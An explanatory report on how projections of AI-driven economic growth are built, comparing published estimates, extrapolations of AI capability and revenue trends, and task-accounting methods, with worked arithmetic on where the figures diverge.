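# Projections of exponential growth from AI: how they are built and how economists have tested them

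## What the projections claim and how growth is counted

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what a country or the world produces. US output has grown by about 3% a year on average since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, banks, consultancies and AI developers have published projections of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to that rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares projections ranging from 0.1% to 30% a year.

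Much of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but some of it exists because the figures measure different things, over different periods and for different parts of the world.

### GDP, productivity and the growth-accounting identity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth figures normally refer to "real" GDP, which excludes the effect of price changes. GDP counts production even when it makes no one better off. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Acemoglu (2024) gives a deliberately speculative example in which AI brings more manipulative social media and more spending on defence against cyberattacks, so that measured GDP rises by 2% while welfare falls by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

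Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It strips out growth that comes from more people working, but it still rises when firms simply buy each worker more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain: better methods, better organisation, new knowledge. Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, and TFP is whatever remains in the growth-accounting identity:

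*output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)*

The two shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe a path for the US economy without AI in which TFP grows by 1% a year, capital by 2% and the labour force by 0.33%, and workers receive 60% of income. Output growth is then 1 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 0.33), which comes to 2%. Output per worker grows by 2 − 0.33, or 1.67%.

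If AI adds one percentage point to TFP growth, output growth rises at once from 2% to 3%. It then rises further because a more productive economy also invests more, which raises capital per worker (economists call this capital deepening). If capital ends up growing as fast as output, the identity gives output growth of about 3.7%, an increase of 1.67 points (1 divided by the labour share of 0.6).

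This is why the same effect of AI can appear as a small number or a larger one. Acemoglu's headline estimate is that TFP rises by at most 0.66% over ten years. If capital rises proportionately, GDP rises by 0.93–1.16%, and if investment responds as it did to earlier automation, by at most about 1.4–1.56%. He points out that the additional investment comes out of consumption and so does not add to welfare. The gap is larger in the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI raises TFP by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3% by 2030. A 13.8% larger capital stock accounts for more than five percentage points of the GDP increase.

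### Four kinds of growth that people call exponential

Take an economy with an output of 100 that would grow by 2% a year without AI.

A **level effect** makes the economy permanently larger but raises growth only temporarily. Suppose AI adds 10% to output over ten years in an economy that otherwise grows 2% a year. Growth runs at about 3% for that decade, which looks like an acceleration, and then falls back to 2%. Arnon (2025) projects a level effect in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. In his projection, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades to less than 0.04 points, leaving GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

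A **growth effect** permanently raises the growth rate, for example from 2% to 4% a year. Only this pattern, in which output multiplies by the same factor every year, is exponential in the mathematical sense.

With a **rising growth rate**, output grows by a larger percentage each year. In the example below, growth is 2% in year one and rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 11% in year ten and 31% in year thirty.

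Some models go further and project **infinite output in finite time**, which economists call a singularity. This happens when the growth rate rises in proportion to output. If output starts at 100 and initially grows at 2% a year, it follows the formula 100 ÷ (1 − 0.02 × years), which grows without limit as year fifty approaches. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model must leave out whatever would eventually limit growth.

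| Pattern | Rule in this example | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% a year | 122 | 181 |
| Level effect | 10% extra over ten years, then 2% a year | 134 | 199 |
| Growth effect | 4% a year | 148 | 324 |
| Rising growth rate | 2% in year one, a point more each year | 187 | about 9,000 |
| Infinite output in finite time | growth proportional to output, 2% at the start | 125 | 250 |

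After ten years, the economy in the bottom row, whose output is heading to infinity, is smaller than the one with a modest one-off gain. After thirty, it is still smaller than the one growing steadily at 4%, and it passes 1,000 only in year 45. An observer could therefore learn very little from a decade of GDP data about which curve the economy is on, and a projection that stops after ten years can also leave the question open.

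At an annual growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years: 35 years at 2%, just under 18 at 4%, five at 15% and 2.6 at 30%. In the literature, "explosive growth" usually means that world output grows by at least 30% a year.

Projections can also combine the patterns. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2023, combined a level gain of 18% over ten years with a lasting extra percentage point of growth from faster innovation. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reports that output nearly doubles in twenty years on that path. The Brookings baseline of 1.5% annual productivity growth gives a 33% increase over the same period.

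### The headline figures side by side

Academics wrote several of the best-known projections. Besides Acemoglu, they include Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two French economists who published theirs in 2024, and Arnon at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have produced two more, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) and *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). A brief on the later paper says that it does not necessarily represent the OECD's official views. The 2023 reports by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani at the bank Goldman Sachs and by the McKinsey Global Institute come from finance and consulting.

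All of these are estimates of what AI will or could add, given inputs their authors consider reasonable. Acemoglu presents his estimate as an upper bound and says that forecasting AI's effect on the economy is extremely difficult.

Three others are scenarios, which work out what would follow if certain assumptions held. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that AI learns to do every task humans can do, after twenty years in their baseline and five in an aggressive variant, and simulate the consequences. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built *GATE*, a model of the world economy that users can run with their own settings, at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues published their three scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the developer of the AI model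 Claude. They write that these are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The paper gives its authors' views, not necessarily Anthropic's, but readers may want to know that its publisher belongs to a company that sells AI.

The last column of the table shows the figures converted, where possible, into additional output growth in percentage points a year, averaged over the period. A total over several years is converted by dividing its logarithm by the number of years. The conversion of Aghion and Bunel's TFP figure uses a multiplier of 1.5 for capital deepening, which Cunningham reports from their paper.

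| Author | Date | Kind | Quantity | Period | Published figure | Extra output growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Estimate (upper bound) | TFP, US | 10 years | 0.66% in total | 0.09–0.12 |
| Arnon | Sept 2025 | Estimate | TFP and GDP, US | to 2035 | 1.5% in total | 0.15 |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | 2024 | Estimate | TFP, US | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.4–0.9 |
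| OECD, Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | Estimate | Labour productivity, highly exposed G7 countries | 10 years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 |
| McKinsey | June 2023 | Estimate | Productivity, 47 countries | not comparable | 0.1–0.6 points a year | 0.1–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Estimate | TFP | 10 years | 0.68 points a year | about 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Estimate | Labour productivity, US | 10 years after wide adoption | 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
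| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Sept 2026 | Scenario | GDP, US | 2024 to start of 2030 | 1.6% in total | 0.3 |
| The same, substantial | Sept 2026 | Scenario | GDP, US | 2024 to start of 2030 | 8.3% in total | 1.3 |
| The same, extreme | Sept 2026 | Scenario | GDP, US | 2024 to start of 2030 | 32.4% in total | 4.7 |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline | March 2024 | Scenario | GDP, advanced economy | full automation after 20 years | 18% a year | no clean conversion |
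| Epoch AI, *GATE* | March 2025 | Scenario | World output | by 2035 | 30% a year | no clean conversion |

Average growth rates don't show how growth changes over time in the three Anthropic scenarios. GDP growth in the final year is 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, compared with 2% without AI, so growth in the extreme scenario is rising when the simulation ends. The simulations stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

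The two figures without a conversion are total growth rates, not additions to growth, although Cunningham lists them in a column of additions. The basis for the 18% is also uncertain. In their introduction, Korinek and Suh say only that growth is about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario, while Acemoglu reads their baseline as a doubling of GDP over the next ten years, or about 7% a year. Both rates can be right if growth starts low and reaches 18% as automation nears completion, but then 18% is not the average for the coming decade.

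Epoch AI's 30% figure is the growth rate of world output under its model's default settings. It also assumes that a hypothetical planner chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. In 2025 that planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI, roughly a quarter of world output. According to Cunningham, lead author Ege Erdil has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

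Goldman Sachs also projected a 7% rise in world GDP, a figure often quoted on its own. This is the total increase, equal to about 0.7 points a year if it takes ten years. The 1.5 points a year refer to US labour productivity, and would raise it by about 15% over a decade. McKinsey likewise has a larger figure, which Acemoglu summarises as 1.5–3.4 points a year for advanced economies. It covers other automation technologies as well as generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

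Comparing growth figures in different units can be badly misleading. AI Frontiers compares the 0.71% gain in an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper with Korinek's 18% and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is the total gain in TFP over ten years, while Korinek's is GDP growth in a single year. The ratio is about 250 when both are expressed per year, though this still compares TFP with GDP.

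Some of the estimates can be compared more directly as gains in TFP. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, gives annual gains of 0.07 percentage points for Acemoglu, 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel, and 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 for the three Anthropic scenarios. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's, although both come from the same formula, which multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the savings on that work.

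Korinek and colleagues say their modest scenario is similar to the estimates by Acemoglu and the OECD, and their substantial scenario to the 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies. They also put a Penn Wharton projection in the second group, which is hard to reconcile with Arnon's figure of 1.5% by 2035.

Several of the published projections share a method or an assumption, so they are not fully independent evidence. Arnon and the OECD's G7 study adapt Acemoglu's framework, and so do the estimates for Europe from the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund that Cunningham lists. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that AI could make GDP almost 30% higher after ten years. But they assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, a figure they based on Goldman Sachs and on Baily, Brynjolfsson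 and Korinek.

### The assumptions behind any projection

Every projection assumes, explicitly or not, what AI can do. Economists usually express this as exposure, the share of tasks, weighted by their value, that AI could do or speed up. Acemoglu estimates exposure at 20% of US labour tasks. Arnon uses the same task ratings but gets 40%, because he also counts tasks where AI could do somewhat more than half the work.

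The adoption share is the part of exposed work that people actually do with AI. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030, and firms use it for those tasks 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 4%, 12% and 30% of the economy's work. Moderate differences in each input thus produce a more than sevenfold difference in the result, before counting any difference in the saving per task.

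Projections also depend on whether AI helps workers do tasks faster or takes the tasks over entirely. For the same cost saving, measured TFP rises by the same amount either way, to a first approximation, but the effects on GDP and wages differ. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines and raises the demand for capital. In the extreme scenario, where AI does 90% of its work without a human, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The outcome also depends on how easily other inputs can substitute for the tasks people still do, which is central to the theory of explosive growth.

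Even when AI can do a task, it may be cheaper to have a person do it. Acemoglu assumes that AI can profitably perform only 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. In GATE, spending on AI buys compute, the computing power to train and run AI systems. Compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the additional output is reinvested in AI. This loop can accelerate growth, but frictions in building up capital slow the process, and users can add limits to the model, such as scarce natural resources.

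The remaining assumption, about research, largely determines whether a projection shows a level effect or faster growth. Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on science because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. Arnon's projection also leaves out innovation. Korinek and Suh find that sufficient automation of research can produce a growth singularity. Korinek, Jones and colleagues include research, but even in their extreme scenario AI makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030, because physical tasks slow research and the gains take decades to build up. They say this figure is probably a lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

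## Extending the growth curves of the AI industry to the whole economy

The simplest argument for exponential growth extrapolates the AI industry's past growth, without modelling tasks, firms or research. Several measures of the industry have multiplied by a roughly constant factor every year. If they continue to do so, AI systems will complete months of skilled work unaided within a few years, and the companies selling them will have revenue equal to the GDP of a large country. Total output would then have to grow at roughly the same rate.

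Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that the social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". On this view, each equal step in intelligence costs many times more than the last, but is worth so much that investors keep paying. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses revenue as one of several ways to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. It reasons that if the revenue trend continues long enough, revenue will reach a level that only AI able to do most paid work could generate.

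Anthropic has pointed investors to the same curve. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement of a $30 billion funding round, in which the company put its run rate (its latest monthly revenue scaled up to a year) at $14 billion and said this had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative global impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and calls it probably too low. If that total covers the six years from 2026, it averages $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3% of last year's world GDP of $118 trillion, which is a large sum but far short of explosive growth.

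### Task length and capability scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It first records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The longest horizon METR had published by May 2026 was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current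 tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend because a 20% cut equals only a little more than a month of progress.

Seven doublings would turn 16 hours into about 2,000 hours, a working year. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach that level in the summer of 2028.

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that AI can do, but not their economic value. Even if AI could do all paid work shorter than its horizon, a doubling from eight hours to sixteen would add only the tasks that take between eight and sixteen hours. If each doubling added 5% of all paid work, a horizon that doubled every four months would add 15 percentage points a year. That growth would be linear, and it would end once AI could do all paid work. For value to grow exponentially, each doubling would have to add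 a fixed multiple of the work added by the one before, which also could not last because the total cannot exceed 100%. Someone who believes in the extrapolation can answer that the longest tasks include founding companies and running research programmes, and that these are worth far more than the wages now paid for them. That may be right, but supporting it would take evidence beyond the time horizon.

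With a 50% success threshold, workers who hand over day-long tasks also have to check every result and redo half of them, and in some jobs the checking takes nearly as long as the work.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score. GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the index grows linearly. Its statistical method places models and test questions on one scale, where a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. The odds therefore grow exponentially, but they are not something people buy. The index's zero point and the size of a point are also arbitrary, so the 11% difference between the two scores does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is 11% more capable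 than GPT-5.

Benchmarks also tend to test work with a checkable answer. They cover little physical work, and little paid work that involves looking after others, negotiating, or taking responsibility when something goes wrong. A model could get the top score on every test in the index even if most wages were paid for work the tests don't cover.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue avoids part of this problem because customers have decided that the product is worth its price. It is therefore the best of the three series for economic purposes. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

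Anthropic's latest run rate is $81 billion, as of 31 October 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic's potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available* reports that this was $10 billion more than a month earlier and up from $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic calculates it by annualising 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscription fees. The $81 billion figure comes from a company filing, where Anthropic cautions that outsiders have not verified the underlying data and that the number is neither revenue under accounting rules nor a forecast, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes.

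OpenAI's figure is less certain. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put it at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The closest confirmation is a November interview in which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a similar figure for the end of September.

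The two numbers are based on different ways of counting revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September the press widely reported an OpenAI run rate of $70 billion, which was an attempt to restate the $50 billion using Anthropic's method.

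### Running the curve forward

Adding the two published figures gives $131 billion. In mid-2026 the same sum came to roughly $105 billion. The time until revenue *R* reaches some larger amount *Y*, if it multiplies by *m* each year, is

*years = ln(Y ÷ R) ÷ ln(m)*

US GDP is about $31 trillion. Tenfold yearly growth from the mid-2026 figure would pass that in about two and a half years, and threefold growth in just over five. The table starts from $131 billion instead. The tenfold rate is how Anthropic describes its own past growth. The threefold rate comes from OpenAI, which expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The 1.7 is roughly the yearly multiple that would take Anthropic from its present run rate to its 2028 revenue target of $190–200 billion,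 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

| Revenue multiplies each year by | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years to reach $31 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.3 trillion | $13 trillion | $131 trillion | $13,100 trillion | 2.4 |
| 3 | $0.39 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $32 trillion | 5.0 |
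| 1.7 | $0.22 trillion | $0.38 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 10.3 |

The crossing date depends far more on the yearly growth multiple *m* than on the starting point. Counting OpenAI at $70 billion makes the crossing only about three weeks earlier at tenfold growth and seven weeks earlier at threefold. *m* has been falling. Three months of tenfold yearly growth would have turned $105 billion into about $187 billion, and threefold growth would have turned it into $138 billion. The actual sum is below both, even though its OpenAI figure is a month more recent than its Anthropic figure.

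Anthropic's quarterly revenue shows the slowdown more clearly. It rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). In the third it reached $16.96 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. A company's revenue would multiply by 36 in a year if it kept growing at the second-quarter rate, but only by 4.6 at the third-quarter rate.

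### What gives way first

Growth would slow well before revenue equaled GDP, partly because customers' budgets are limited. Workers receive about 60% of income, which puts the US wage bill at about $18.6 trillion. If revenue tripled every year, AI companies would collect more than that after four and a half years, and employers would have to pay them the equivalent of every salary in the country. The companies sell worldwide, but world GDP is only about four times US GDP, and a ceiling four times higher would extend tenfold annual growth by seven months or threefold growth by fifteen.

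Computing power is the other limit. Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, PYMNTS reports. At that ratio, the $13 trillion of revenue in the tenfold row would require $7.7 trillion of compute in a single year, a quarter of US GDP. Anthropic has committed to pay about $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, enough for about $120 billion of revenue at the same ratio. It can sign more contracts, and each dollar may buy more computing later, but nobody has arranged the capacity for another tenfold year.

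Revenue can in principle exceed GDP, because it counts the same product more than once. A baker's revenue includes the cost of the flour, which the miller has already counted. GDP adds up value added, which is what each business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. By the PYMNTS ratio, Anthropic pays 59 cents of each dollar of revenue for compute, so at most 41 cents is its own value added, or $33 billion a year on an $81 billion run rate. The other 59 cents become revenue for cloud companies, chip designers and power suppliers, whose value added counts toward US GDP only where they produce in the US.

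PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report from The Information that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Value added equals pay plus depreciation plus operating profit, so OpenAI's was positive only if its pay and depreciation together exceeded $10.9 billion, unless statisticians treat the cost of training new models as investment. AI companies also buy from each other. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include other AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers.

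AI's benefit to the economy can exceed the AI industry's revenue. A programmer who pays $200 a month for a tool may get thousands of dollars' worth of work from it, and the excess appears in their employer's output. Because revenue can either understate or overstate the benefit, most economists start from tasks instead.

### How a fast-growing sector enters GDP growth

A sector adds to GDP growth in proportion to its size:

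*contribution to GDP growth ≈ sector's share of GDP × sector's real growth rate*

The combined run rate of $131 billion equals 0.42% of US GDP. If all of it were value added in the US, which is a generous assumption, tripling it in a year (growth of 200%) would contribute 0.85 percentage points to GDP growth. If only 41% of it were value added, the contribution would be 0.35 points, close to the annual average in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

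The formula also yields explosive growth if the sector keeps tripling every year. Its share then roughly triples too, and on the generous count it adds 0.8 points to growth in the first year, 2.5 in the second, 7 in the third and nearly 20 in the fourth. Total growth passes 30% in the fifth year. GDP growth in the first year would look like that of an ordinary good year.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the economy keeps growing by 2% while customers spend more on AI. If a company pays for AI by cancelling $1 million of other software, the AI sector grows by $1 million, the older software sector shrinks by the same amount, and GDP does not change. GDP rises only when the people and equipment that AI frees produce something else, or when the buyer produces more than before. Most of the disagreement between economists and people who extend revenue curves is about this step from AI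 revenue to GDP.

Falling prices complicate the arithmetic further, because the more a sector's price falls, the less its extra output adds to GDP growth. Real growth measures quantities, so a sector that triples its output while its price falls by two-thirds has grown by 200% with no change in revenue. If that sector starts at 1% of the economy and nothing else changes, GDP rises by 2% when valued at the old prices and by 0.7% at the new ones. US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which here gives growth of about 1.3%.

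Whether the sector's share then rises or falls depends on how strongly demand responds to price (the price elasticity of demand). After a 90% price cut, customers with an elasticity of 1.5 buy about 32 times as much, and revenue triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about three times as much, and revenue falls by two-thirds. Usage can therefore grow rapidly while the sector's share of GDP shrinks, so charts of usage alone don't show whether the share is rising. Recent experience favours the first case. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and its third-quarter revenue still rose by nearly 50% on the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it also released better models in those months, which makes the effect of price hard to isolate.

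### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Most things that grow exponentially for a while turn out to follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve, in which

*growth rate = r × (1 − revenue ÷ ceiling)*

When revenue is 1% of the ceiling, an S-curve grows at 99% of its initial rate *r* and looks exponential. If the $131 billion starts out tripling each year towards a ceiling of $10 trillion, the S-curve gives $383 billion after one year and the pure exponential gives $393 billion. That $10 billion gap is half the difference between two accounting methods' figures for OpenAI's run rate alone. After three years the figures are $2.6 trillion and $3.5 trillion, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the forecast has lost most of its use.

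Guessing the ceiling early is just as risky. An S-curve fitted to Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026 levels off at about $19.5 billion a quarter, or $78 billion a year. By 31 October, Anthropic's annual run rate was already $81 billion. Such a curve fits three points exactly whatever the truth is, so the good fit was no evidence that the ceiling was right.

The slowdown has competing explanations. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its growth rate could decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weak third quarter on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', mentions claims of a seasonal dip, and expects growth to pick up again. October's $10 billion rise fits his view. The Wall Street Journal's sources likewise blame OpenAI's two flat months largely on the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2. If customers are switching suppliers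 as one overtakes another in model quality, neither company's figures are much evidence of how large the industry can grow. There is also little precedent for this growth. Willison quotes Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, who could find no company in any industry or era that had grown its own revenue this fast at this size. VandeHei was speaking in April, when Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion.

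People who extend the curves have a good reply to talk of S-curves, which is that earlier announcements of a flattening were wrong. Late in 2024 several news outlets reported that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Epoch AI has since found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Developers had begun to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and to let them reason for longer, so a new S-curve started as the old one flattened. A series of such curves can look exponential for decades, as it did for computer chips. Anthropic is counting on another one. On Mowshowitz's reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if this fails.

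This record is a reason for caution about predicting the year in which capability will stop improving. It is less relevant to revenue, because a capability score has no known maximum, while the AI industry's share of GDP cannot exceed 100%. The industry could keep tripling its revenue for much more than five years only if the rest of the economy grew faster than any country has ever recorded.

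## Adding up savings on individual tasks

Most mainstream forecasts add up AI's savings on individual tasks across the economy. The forecaster estimates how much of people's work AI could take over or speed up, how much of that work firms will hand to AI, and how much each task then saves. The economists Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method, yet the forecasts they cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. Most of that spread comes from differences in the estimates forecasters use as inputs.

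### From one task to the whole economy

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper to carry out, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. With many tasks, the gains add up:

*TFP gain ≈ Σ (task's share of GDP × proportional fall in the task's cost)*

Suppose invoicing accounts for 2% of GDP and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% less labour and capital, or 0.2% more output with the same amount. Firms will also react, perhaps by moving some clerks to other work, but for a small saving these reactions add almost nothing. If staff were already working where they were worth most, a clerk who changes jobs produces about as much in the new one as in the old. Hulten's theorem therefore relies on savings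 being small and prices reflecting costs.

Two steps turn it into the formula that forecasters use. The share of GDP that AI affects is the share of tasks exposed to AI multiplied by the share of those tasks in which using AI pays. The fall in a task's cost is the saving on labour multiplied by labour's share of the cost, because the task also uses offices and equipment that AI does not make cheaper. Putting these together gives

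*TFP gain = exposure × share profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour share*

Acemoglu sets exposure at 20% and the profitable share at 23%, so AI affects 4.6% of GDP. He sets the labour cost saving at 27% and the labour share at 53.5%, so the affected tasks become 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives his productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% for these four inputs, and get 6.8%.

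### Which input makes the difference

The last column of this table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces one of his inputs at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | TFP gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
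| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| All four | 0.66% | 6.84% | 10.3 | 6.84% |

Exposure matters most. Changing exposure and the profitable share together takes the result to 4.3%, so those two inputs explain most of the gap.

Aghion and Bunel say they took their labour share of 57% from Acemoglu for lack of a better estimate. With that share, his formula gives 0.71%, the figure in an earlier draft of his paper, so the two papers' labour shares apparently differ only because he later revised his.

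Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could significantly cut the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel cite a similar figure, 18.5% for advanced countries, from another task-by-task study, by Gmyrek and colleagues. But for their baseline they use 60%, which Pizzinelli and colleagues estimated for the United States from the abilities that jobs require. They assume that this share of tasks is close to the corresponding share of GDP.

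For the AI of 2023, an exposure of 20% is better supported than 60%, but the forecast covers ten years and so depends on how much AI will be able to do by the end of that period. About 62% of US workers have what Korinek and colleagues call cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. An exposure of 60% therefore assumes that AI will reach nearly all of this work. From data on the use of Claude in late 2025, Korinek and colleagues estimate that people were already using AI for tasks that make up 14% of work. They consider this conservative because it gives assistive use half weight and ignores tasks for which few people use Claude. If 14% is roughly right, a ceiling of 20% in the mid-2030s looks too low.

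The evidence for the profitable share is weaker. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that at current costs US firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that Acemoglu's use of this figure assumes costs will not fall for a decade, and that computer vision is too narrow a field to support generalisations about generative AI. In Svanberg's model, the profitable share reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, the rate that Besiroglu and Hobbhahn (2022) estimated for computing, and about 80% if costs halve every year.

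The objection about costs is sound, but even with cheap computing, firms may need to reorganize before AI raises productivity. Aghion and Bunel's own account of electricity shows such a delay. Early electric factories kept the layout of the water mill, with machines along one central drive shaft. The productivity gains arrived about thirty years after the invention, once each machine had its own small motor and owners could rearrange the floor. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was doing about 10% of the work it could do in mid-2026, and even in their modest scenario the share reaches 20% by 2030. Acemoglu's 23% would require slower uptake than in that scenario.

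Both sides take the labour cost saving from the same few trials with programmers, writers and customer service staff. Acemoglu leaves out the largest gain, 56% for programmers, because the task in that trial was so narrowly defined. He also thinks his average may be too high because the early trials covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his estimate from 0.66% to at most 0.53%. The reduction would be the same if, for example, a quarter of the exposed work were hard and AI saved a fifth as much on it as on the easy tasks.

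This distinction has held up better than his exposure figure. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on problems with checkable answers, which hard tasks lack. But an adjustment of one fifth depends on a judgement about which tasks are hard, and AI developers are trying to reduce the number of those tasks.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input. Outcomes near the ends of this range are more likely than they would be if the inputs were independent, because better and cheaper AI would raise exposure, the profitable share and the saving per task together.

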